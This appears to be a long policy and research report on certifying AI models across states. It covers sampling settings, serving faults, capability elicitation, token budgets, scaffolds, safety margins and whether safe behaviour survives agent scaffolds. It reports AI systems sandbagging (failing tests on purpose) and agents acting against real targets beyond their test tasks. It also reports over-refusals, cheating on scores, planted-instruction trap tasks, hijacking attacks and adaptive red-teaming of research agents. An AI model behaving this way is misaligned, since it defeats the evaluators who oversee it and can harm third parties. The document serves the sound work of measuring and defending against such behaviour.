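In the earlier example, where a refusal has score 4 and a harmful answer has score 0, the harmful answer comes up 1.8% of the time at T = 1 without top_p. With top_p at 0.95 it never comes up, because the refusal alone has a probability of 98.2% and the software discards everything else. At T = 2 with the same top_p, the refusal's probability is only 88%, so the software keeps both answers and the harmful one comes up 12% of the time. A certificate that gave the temperature but omitted top_p would leave the rate of harmful answers unknown.

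These small effects are compatible with the large ones in the pilot. The pilot's GSM8K gap came from faults that turned right answers into wrong ones, and the later exercise began by matching the set-ups, which exposes such faults.

The token limits also differed. One limit in the pilot was low enough to cut answers short. In the cybersecurity tests, a limit of 2.5 million gave much the same results as 5 million, because both models stopped gaining from extra tokens before 1 million. A much lower limit would have had a large effect, since Model F needed about 125,000 tokens to reach a 50% success rate on Intercode.

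Agents can also work around an obstacle, which a model answering one question cannot do. When testers removed the Python tool, both agents ran Python through Bash instead. On Intercode, this took Model E 13 times as many tokens and Model F 120 times as many. With a tight token budget, removing the tool might well have lowered the score, but the testers changed only one setting at a time and so did not test such combinations.

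An effect can be real without being statistically significant. A prompt that asked for explicit reasoning lowered Model E's score on Intercode from 67.5% to 62.0%, a drop about as large as the gap between the institutes on GSM8K. Seah and colleagues caution that their confidence intervals were wide and that two openly released models may not represent others. Tests of newer agents have found larger effects from the scaffold.

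The exercise also exposed faults in the test environment. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", and 4 of 10 attempts failed as a result. In another, the agent could not download a file that the testers could open in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. Many of these puzzles could still be solved another way, but a low score in a faulty environment is poor evidence that the weights lack a skill.

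Two laboratories can also get the same result on every attempt and still publish different numbers, because they can score repeated attempts differently. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not on others. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, its average score on that puzzle is 20%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 89%. The chance of at least one success is more relevant to a capability claim, because an attacker can usually try again.

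### What the network's guidance asks testers to record

In July 2026 the group, by then renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first best-practice document. It separates how testers generate outputs from how they score them. Testers should always score different models with the same criteria and the same human or automated graders. They can generate outputs differently for each model if the purpose is to find out what each can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

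The document asks testers to record and justify temperature, top_p and top_k, and to report how much reasoning they allowed. They should also record which company served the model, any known details of how, and whether safeguards were on. They should keep full logs, record the versions of the model and the test code, and report uncertainty with every result. Testers who improve their prompts as they go should tune them on one set of questions and compute the final score on the rest. The document suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score as a starting point.

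The guidance mostly concerns capability tests with automated scoring. It excludes tests of safeguards, of how often a model behaves in a given way, and of agents, though it says much of its advice also applies to agents. It therefore provides no agreed method for three of the four kinds of claim an interstate certificate might make. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that in February 2026 the members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems but had not settled how. After the July meeting in Seoul, they planned further guidance with particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

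China is also absent from the network, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US said its participation was meant to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A Chinese regulator would have little reason to accept the network's methods on trust, and would need enough detail to repeat the tests itself.

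### The same weights on different computers

The computers that run a model can change its output even when the prompts and sampling settings are identical. One cause is numerical precision. Developers often publish weights with 16 bits for each number, and a company that serves the model may round them to 8 bits, a step called quantisation. For a model with 405 billion weights, this cuts the memory needed from about 810 gigabytes to 405. Rounding slightly changes the scores for the next token. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can reverse their order and lead the model to choose a different word, which then affects the rest of the answer.

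Rounding weights to a lower precision makes it harder to use a hash to identify what a certificate covers. An 8-bit copy has a different hash from the original, even though people call them the same model. But some software rounds the weights as it loads the original file, so the hash matches even though the numbers used in the calculation differ. A certificate for weights should therefore name the precision as well as the file.

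Outputs can also differ because of the order of the arithmetic. Computers round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding 0.004 again still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can affect the order. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that outputs vary for this reason even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

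Larger differences come from how companies set up their servers. In 2025, Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, sent the same tool-use requests to outside hosting companies, and some returned many more malformed tool calls than Moonshot's own service did. That September, Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, described three infrastructure faults that had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One sent some requests to servers meant for a different length of input. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third could make the software drop the most likely next token. Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the decline that users were reporting.

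The network's document recommends that testers guard against such faults by checking that their early results roughly match the developer's published scores. This catches large errors, but a match on multiple-choice questions does not establish that results on long agent tasks will also match, or that the model will refuse the same requests.

### One state tests another's published weights

Published weights let a government test a foreign model without the developer's help. The US institute from the 2024 pilot became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has since tested several Chinese models. (The newest notices from its parent body, NIST, call it CAISSI.)

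CAISI's first large evaluation of this kind, in autumn 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (V3.1, R1 and R1-0528) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that even the most secure DeepSeek model was on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task. It also reported that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers to politically sensitive questions.

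Such a test can work well for tracing a behavior to the weights, as the political result shows. The weights ran on American servers, so a filter in China cannot have produced those answers. The tendency came from training, and anyone who downloads the weights gets it too.

CAISI (2026) tested a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. The model was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, but it performed like one released eight months earlier on CAISI's benchmarks. Both results may be correct, since the benchmarks differ, just as Model E looked strong on Intercode and weak on Cybench.

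The American testers chose their benchmarks in advance to avoid favouring a result. However, some questions are secret, including those in PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite programs in another programming language. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data but also prevents China from repeating the test. The two states would need a third party that both trust to hold the questions.

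The fullest recent example is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers, using an 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve one to its users. They followed Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced its published scores on two benchmarks.

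They judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software.

These results are sensitive to small changes in the test setup. On the maths benchmarks, the testers used a prompt from Z.ai that only told the model to give its explanation, exact answer and confidence level in a fixed format. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. The best and worst of the five models compared were less than 4 points apart on each of those benchmarks, so leaving out the prompt could have moved GLM-5.2 from level with the others to clearly last.

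The GLM-5.2 assessment also reports a score of 21.4%, with an error of about one point, on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. About two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, without explaining the difference.

That joint test was of Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A certificate stating that K3 could not carry out such an attack would have been false, despite its reassuring average score.

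None of these evaluations covers the service the developer runs in China. CAISI did not query Z.ai's online service and expected that tests of it might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Undisclosed filters and instructions could make the service safer or more dangerous than the bare weights, and the company can change them, or the weights, without telling anyone. Testing the weights also cannot show what the company does with users' conversations.

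The results are most useful to people who run the weight file themselves. An American hospital that installed GLM-5.2 with the tested settings would have fairly good evidence about the model in its system. A tourist using Z.ai's app in Beijing would have much weaker evidence, even though the app's model is also called GLM-5.2. If a foreign tester evaluated the online service instead, they could observe the real product but could not confirm which weights produced the answers.

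Other states have begun testing the same family of models. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation of the next version, GLM-5.3, on 30 October 2026 and found it more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). An American or European regulator would have to check which benchmark, token budget and scaffold the Japanese testers used before comparing that figure with its own.

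### Settings that two states have to fix

Two laboratories could start with a reference run, in which both test the same weights on the same questions and compare scores before either issues a result. They should expect the scores to differ somewhat by chance. If each asks 1,000 questions drawn separately from one pool, and the model's true score is 95%, their scores will usually be within about 2 percentage points of each other. If both ask the same questions, the difference should be smaller. A gap like the one between 89.9% and 96.4% means the set-ups differ, and the laboratories should exchange code and logs until they find out how.

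To test a claim about a model's capabilities, the two states should start with matching set-ups. Each should then be free to try harder than the other to get a high score, and the certificate should use the higher score once both states have checked that it is genuine.

| Setting | What both states write down | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and precision | Hash of the exact file, and the number of bits used when it runs | American testers chose 8-bit GLM-5.2 to match Z.ai's apparent practice |
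| Serving | Host, hardware, software version, maximum input length, and the format that separates the user's text from the model's | Some hosts of Kimi K2 returned many malformed tool calls |
| Sampling | Temperature, top_p and top_k | Model E lost about 39% of its Intercode score as temperature rose |
| Length and effort | Longest answer, total token budget, amount of reasoning | Token limits helped to cause the GSM8K gap |
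| Prompt | Full text, worked examples and language | SQuAD 2.0 scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 |
| Tools and environment | Tool list, scaffold version, files, internet access | A wrong file name caused 4 of 10 attempts at one puzzle to fail |
| Safeguards | Which ones are on, for each test | CAISI switched off American companies' filters for capability tests and left them on for safeguard tests |
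| Questions | Benchmark version, and which questions the testers used for tuning | DeepSeek V4 Pro was two or eight months behind, depending on the benchmarks |
| Scoring | Parsing code, instructions to graders, and checks against human judgement | Parsing errors also contributed to the GSM8K gap |
| Attempts | Number per question, whether the score is an average or "at least one success", and the margin of error | Kimi K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts |

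## Measuring what the weights can do when tools are added

Once two laboratories can reproduce each other's baseline score, each has to try to beat it, because a certificate that the weights lack a dangerous skill is a claim about the highest score any affordable configuration could get. Testers call these attempts to raise the score capability elicitation.

### How testers look for the highest score

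Refusals and filters may hide a hosted model's hacking skill, so the tester first asks the developer for a version without them. The tester then adds a scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. A simple and common design called ReAct is little more than a loop in which the model requests a tool and receives the result. For a hacking test, the tools would include a command line, a Python interpreter and publicly available attack programs, with instructions for using them.

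The scaffold also needs a large token budget. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, often about 200,000 tokens, and a long attack produces far more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model summarise the earlier part of a run whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, so that runs could continue for millions of tokens.

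They also let the model submit an answer, keep working and submit again. This raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points on all five benchmarks where they measured the effect. In half the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, the extra submissions added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without it. Whether testers should give such feedback depends on which attacker they have in mind. Someone breaking into a computer learns at once whether the attempt worked, but someone following a recipe for a toxin may not.

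A bigger budget does not always make up for a poor approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents that train other models. On harder tasks, which needed a strategy the agents had not started with, they mostly used extra tokens to refine their first plan. Testers therefore try several scaffolds and keep the best result. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI agents, reports preliminary signs that different models suit different scaffolds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct, and OpenAI's GPT-5 with Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions and others rate the proposals before the agent acts.

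Someone also has to read the transcripts. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also searched for cheating, which raises a score without the skill the test is meant to measure.

The last step is to check whether the score has stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score y at the full budget B with the score at half of it:

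g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

The measure g is the number of percentage points that a tenfold larger token budget would add if the score kept rising at the same rate. A rise from 46% at 25 million tokens to 49% at 50 million gives a g of about 10. A score counts as flat when g is below 1. On 71 hacking puzzles, none of the ten models' scores were flat at 50 million tokens, so those scores are only lower bounds on what the weights can do.

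### Office tasks with and without instructions

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, April 2026) shows how low a score can fall when testers leave out something basic. The benchmark has 44 tasks in a simulated office with working copies of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack. After each run, a program compares the services' databases with their earlier state, so the score depends on what the agent changed, not what it reported.

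Twenty of the tasks are ordinary work, such as updating an on-call rota. The other 24 contain a trap, such as a document with planted instructions or a request that would send confidential figures outside the company. A harmful action on one of these scores below zero, and the unsafe-action rate is the share of runs in which that happens. Li and colleagues tested six models with four scaffolds in 33 combinations, usually running each task five times, for 7,224 runs in total.

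They varied two parts of the operating instructions. One was a set of reference files on how to call each service, which the agent could open when needed. The other was a prompt with ten general rules, five on safety and five on doing the work properly. The results below are from OpenClaw, the only scaffold on which they ran every model.

| Model | Tasks completed, no instructions | Tasks completed, both sets | Unsafe-action rate, both sets |
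|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 63% | 23% |
| GLM-5 | 3% | 60% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 58% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 56% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 53% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 39% | 23% |

Without instructions, the agents invented commands, and between 39% and 65% of runs ended within three steps. Li and colleagues call the low scores an "information floor", meaning that the agents lacked information about the services but did not necessarily lack the skill. A certificate based on these scores would have listed Claude Opus 4.6 as unable to do office work, although the same weights completed 63% of the tasks with instructions for the tools.

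With full instructions, the top five models were within 10 points of each other, and the differences were not statistically significant. Instructions mattered much more than the choice among those five. The models ranked differently on unsafe actions. Opus 4.6, which had the highest success rate, and the weakest model both had the highest unsafe-action rate. A relying state can therefore learn little from a capability score about how safely an agent will work.

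The choice of scaffold mattered most when instructions were missing. Without them, GPT-5.4 completed 30% of tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, because Codex already includes explanations of some tools for the model. With full instructions, results from the companies' own scaffolds and OpenClaw differed by at most 6 points.

The gains may be smaller on new work, because Li and colleagues improved the instructions on the same tasks they used for scoring. The scores are also very uncertain because there were only 20 ordinary tasks, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 42% to 82%. Li and colleagues have no human score for comparison, and they designed the trap tasks to provoke unsafe actions, so an ordinary office might see fewer unsafe actions. Developers have released stronger models since.

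### Does a better scaffold or a bigger budget still matter?

METR's comparison of scaffolds suggests that, once a scaffold works properly, replacing it with a more polished one may add little. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. People had asked whether METR's general-purpose scaffolds understated time horizons, given how much effort companies had put into their commercial coding agents. METR therefore ran Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex.

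METR compared the scaffolds by randomly resampling its results many times and counting how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would give, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. One likely reason the commercial agents did not do significantly better is that companies build them for people who check in as the work goes on. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user. METR also admits that its adapted versions of the commercial agents were rough, and it tested only two models, both from 2025.

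METR also found that raising the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary time horizon.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found much larger effects in hacking tests. In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security firm Irregular, reported that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The next month, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described a test on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Its results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

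No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. A laboratory that stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks and could have certified that Mythos Preview could not carry one out. AISI explains that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Those are often the tasks that matter most to a regulator. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, so success there does not show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

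These results are more consistent than they seem. The AISI tests of software tasks found gains of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and METR's smaller budget, at 8 million, was already near the top of that range. McFadyen and colleagues also found little gain on software beyond it. Raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points, although the figure varied a lot between models. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, far larger budgets added almost nothing.

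In the hacking tests by AISI and Irregular, newer models also gained more from bigger budgets than older ones did. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, with smaller gains towards the end. A budget that was more than enough for last year's weights may be too small for this year's, and a laboratory can find out only by running the larger test.

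### Working out a safety margin

A score below the danger threshold is enough for a certificate only if it would stay below after people build better systems around the same weights. The safety margin is the gap that a laboratory requires between its best score and the threshold to allow for this and for errors in its own measurement. Time horizons are convenient here because the allowances can be multiplied. If h is the longest horizon that the laboratory found and τ is the threshold, the weights pass when

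h × e × b × s < τ,

where e allows for measurement error, b for attackers with bigger budgets and s for better scaffolds.

Suppose two states agree to refuse a certificate once any system built on the weights can achieve an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. A laboratory tries three scaffolds at 50 million tokens and gets horizons of 2, 3 and 4 hours, so h is the longest of these, 4 hours.

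METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a useful guide for setting e, though it used a 50% success rate. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is about twice the estimate, so the laboratory sets e at 2.

The laboratory estimates b from AISI's hacking results. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, or 7 times as long for 20 times the tokens. If that rate held, tripling the budget would about double the horizon, so a b of 2 would cover attackers who use 150 million tokens on each attempt. The allowance for scaffolds is the least certain. The laboratory guesses 2 because nobody has established how fast scaffolds improve the results of fixed weights on dangerous tasks. The total is 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 hours, and the weights pass.

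A relying state should question the allowance for budgets. The most expensive of AISI's 50-million-token runs cost less than 60 dollars, so at the same prices an attempt with ten times the tokens would cost less than 600 dollars, which many criminals could afford. At AISI's rate, that increase would multiply the horizon by about 4.5. This would bring the total to 72 hours, so the weights would fail.

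The laboratory could replace that estimate with a measurement by running the test at 500 million tokens. If the best measured horizon were 8 hours, the laboratory would no longer need b, and the result, 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 hours, would pass again. Running the test with more tokens can therefore justify a smaller allowance.

The test also needs tasks long enough to measure horizons near the threshold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the longest task in its set of hacking puzzles took 12 hours. Those tasks can support an estimate of 4 hours, but an estimate of 32 hours would be an extrapolation. Software tests face the same difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new, harder tasks and found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours.

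### Weak scaffolds and models that hold back

The allowances in the example cover improvements made after testing, so they cannot make up for a poor test. If a laboratory tested the frontier weights that AISI described with 2.5 million tokens, it would find a horizon of 2 hours, apply the same factors and get 16 hours, well below 40. With 50 million tokens, it would start from 14 hours and get 112. The first laboratory would issue a certificate with apparently plenty of room, even though its small token budget had led it to underestimate the result by more than the gap between 16 and 40 hours.

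Missing instructions can lower a score even more. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 63% of the ClawsBench office tasks with instructions and none without them, and multiplying zero by any margin still gives zero. Before applying a margin, a laboratory should therefore show that its scaffold works, for example by using it to reproduce a known result on harmless tasks that need the same tools.

Testers sometimes deliberately give a model fewer tools than an attacker would. AISI used to give its agents internet access in hacking tests because an attacker would have it. In a few runs, agents used it to act against real targets outside the task, and AISI paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on access as one of the changes it made before resuming most of its work in the autumn. The limits are sensible,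 but attackers don't have to follow them. A certificate should state which tools the testers withheld, and the margin should be wider if a withheld tool would have helped.

A model can also perform below its ability, which may be because it refuses when it shouldn't. In ClawsBench, GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw refused in 39 runs after seeing a message that authentication was disabled, but continued past the same message in Codex. A tester who read only the scores would have mistaken those refusals for a lack of skill.

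A model that recognises a test and fails on purpose is harder to detect. Suppose the weights can support a 14-hour horizon, but the model deliberately fails most tasks longer than 4 hours. The laboratory measures 4 hours and issues the certificate, as in the worked example. A larger budget does not expose the mistake, because the score levels off as it would at a real limit. A better scaffold may not help either.

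Testers can look for signs of strategic underperformance in the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be doing this. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist meant to show whether the results might mislead. Both checks needed the developer's cooperation, and METR expected that extending them to more capable models would take considerable work. A foreign laboratory that has only the model's final answers can do much less, and it should state this limit in its certificate.

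### Which capability claims last, and for how long

If a certificate correctly states that a model's weights can do something, no later scaffold will make that statement false. For example, a certificate could record the finding in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and had not planted a way in.

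A record of what the testers did also stays true, such as that the best of three named scaffolds, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, reached a horizon of 4 hours. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats every measured success rate as a property of the model with a stated harness, budget and set of tasks. Such a record is narrow, because the relying state must still judge what somebody else could achieve with the model.

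Relying states mostly want assurance that the weights cannot support a dangerous skill. A certificate can give this only if it states a threshold, a maximum spend per attempt, the tools that testers allowed, the margin and an end date. The assurance works best for weights far below the threshold. For models near the frontier, it may no longer be possible to certify this for hacking. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level, which includes finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and building attacks on them without human help. A certificate for such a model would have to depend on its safeguards, and therefore on the deployed system.

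The available figures for setting a certificate's end date measure how fast new models improve. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives a doubling time of 40 to 50 days for hacking tasks with 50 million tokens. Fixed weights should improve more slowly, because only the configuration around them changes, so these rates can serve as a pessimistic limit. The worked example left a factor of 4, or two doublings, for later budgets and scaffolds, which would last about seven months at the software rate and about three at the hacking rate. Three to six months is therefore a reasonable first term for weights within a few doublings of the threshold. Weights much further below it could have a year or more.

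The date also has to apply to one exact file. AISI tested two checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) of Mythos Preview that had the same name. The newer one finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier one, and completed a second simulated network that the earlier one had not. METR's practice is looser: it had judged that incremental development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain severe risks, and it checked again when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appeared. A state could accept a similar claim about close successors if the developer had to report each one, but the Mythos result is a good reason to limit the certificate to a single file, identified by its hash.

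An end date is most useful for hosted weights, because the developer can restrict the model if a new test goes badly. Nobody can recall published weights, so if a better scaffold takes them over the threshold after eight months, the certificate lapses but the file stays on thousands of computers. The margin for published weights therefore has to cover the whole period in which people are likely to use them and leave room for gains from fine-tuning. For most strong open-weight models, a laboratory could honestly certify only what it tested and when.

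## Checking whether safe behaviour survives agent software and tools

The evidence offered for a tendency claim often comes from a different configuration than the one the certificate would cover. For example, a developer may publish refusal rates from a bare-model test, while the relying state wants to know how the shop's refund agent behaves. The published rates would be enough if carry-over were good. Several research groups have measured carry-over by giving the same weights the same requests with and without a scaffold and comparing the results.

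### When the scaffold changes the question

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the largest of these comparisons, scored 60,112 answers from six models available in February 2026, using questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. In the sycophancy benchmark, users describe their views and then ask for an opinion, and the safe answer does not simply flatter them. The last benchmark mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, and a model scores well by refusing only the harmful ones.

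Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a notepad and a search function that covered only the question itself. The second added a critic, another copy of the model that looked for unsafe, biased or false content, after which the original copy could revise its answer once. In the third, map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the model (workers) answered them, and a final call combined the results.

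Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% in the ReAct loop and 75.0% with the critic. Before collecting data, Gringras decided to treat average differences within 2 percentage points as negligible, and both of these differences were within that margin. Map-reduce lowered the rate to 68.6%, 7.3 points below direct answers, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

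Part of that fall occurred because three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the workers usually received a sub-question without the answer options. Suppose a passage mentions an old man and a young man at a bank, and the question is which of them forgot his password. The passage doesn't say, and a model given the full question can pick the option "not enough information". But a worker given only "Who is more likely to forget a password?" may answer with the stereotype, which is then passed to the final call. On BBQ questions whose passage doesn't give the answer, DeepSeek V3.2's rate of biased answers rose from 2.7% to 28.9%.

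Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions on five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4, so the missing options explain only part of the loss. The repaired prompts also told the workers to consider the options, and that instruction may have caused some of the recovery.

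A certificate that says only "map-reduce" would omit whether the workers see the original question, a detail that mattered in a small trial of DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions. Gringras's version lost 28 points. The map-reduce chain in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, shows its workers the original question and lost only 4 points on the same questions.

### Why a small average does not predict one system

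| Model | All benchmarks: safe when asked directly | Change under map-reduce | Sycophancy: safe when asked directly | Change under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | 49.0% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | 34.6% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | 42.5% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | 32.2% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +0.9 | 11.0% | +18.8 |
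| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% (three benchmarks) | +0.8 | no data | no data |

On the sycophancy benchmark, Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points under map-reduce, while Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same questions. These changes cancelled out in the average, so the pooled score went only from 33.8% to 34.2% and, on its own, would make the behaviour look almost unchanged.

The size of the problem is easy to estimate. The five changes average about 0.5 points, and their standard deviation s (a measure of how far they spread around that average) is 12.9. If changes in other models follow the same bell-shaped pattern, the 95% range for one more model is

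0.5 ± 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5),

or about 39 points either way. The factor 2.78 is large because five models are weak evidence about a sixth. Asking each model ten times as many questions would give a more precise average but would barely narrow this range, since it reflects differences between the models. A state that reads "scaffolds change safety by less than one point on average" has learned very little about the system in front of it.

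The models may have moved in opposite directions because they differed in how often they repeated the user's politics, values or opinions when splitting a sycophancy question into sub-questions. Opus's sub-questions did so for half of the questions and Llama's for a quarter, and models flattered the user more often when the sub-questions included these details. This is only a correlation, which Gringras found after the fact. Llama also had little room to get worse, having started at 11%.

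An average can also hide changes within one system. If b is the number of questions that a model answers safely when bare but unsafely in the scaffold, and c is the number that go the other way, the measured difference over n questions is

(b − c) / n.

The average score doesn't change when as many answers get worse as get better, however many switch. As a control, Gringras ran a set of factual questions about AI through the same scaffolds. Under map-reduce the score fell by only 0.8 points, yet 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong: roughly 16 in every 100 got worse and 15 got better. An operator whose customers mostly ask the kind of question that got worse would see a much less reliable system than the average score would lead it to expect.

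The critic, a second copy of the model, was instructed to look for bias, which seems to have made the system too cautious. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, and rose slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%, on those whose passage leaves the answer open.

Even the bare test differs from real use, because people rarely give a chatbot a list of options. Gringras gave five models 70 of the sycophancy questions, both as multiple choice and as open questions. The average safe rate was 33.7% for multiple choice and 53.3% for open questions. GPT-5.2 scored best on multiple choice and Opus 4.6 on open questions. A program scored one format and an AI judge the other, so some of the gap may come from the scoring.

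The near-zero averages for the ReAct loop and the critic are weak evidence about agents that act. Only about a quarter of the ReAct runs used a tool, and none of the tools could reach anything outside the question. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, and none tests whether a model will help with weapons or hacking. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce effect from 7.3 points to 5.6, but the effect remains clear.

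The Gemini figures are missing because Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. A laboratory that tests through an online service should check which model answered before it signs anything.

### Refusals inside scientific agents

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, studied behaviour closer to what a safeguard certificate would cover. They gave four OpenAI models 50 requests that openly ask how to make a chemical more harmful. Each model answered on its own and inside five published research agents for chemistry and biology: CACTUS, ChemToolAgent, Biomni, STELLA and DrugAgent. AI judges decided whether each answer gave harmful help.

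In the simplest condition, the testers submitted each request three times as written and counted it as successful if any answer was harmful. They also tried persistent adaptive testing, in which an automated tester keeps adjusting its approach based on earlier replies.

| Model | Plain requests, bare model | Plain requests, five scaffolds | Adaptive testing, bare model | Adaptive testing, five scaffolds |
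|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2–72% | 56% | 36–76% |
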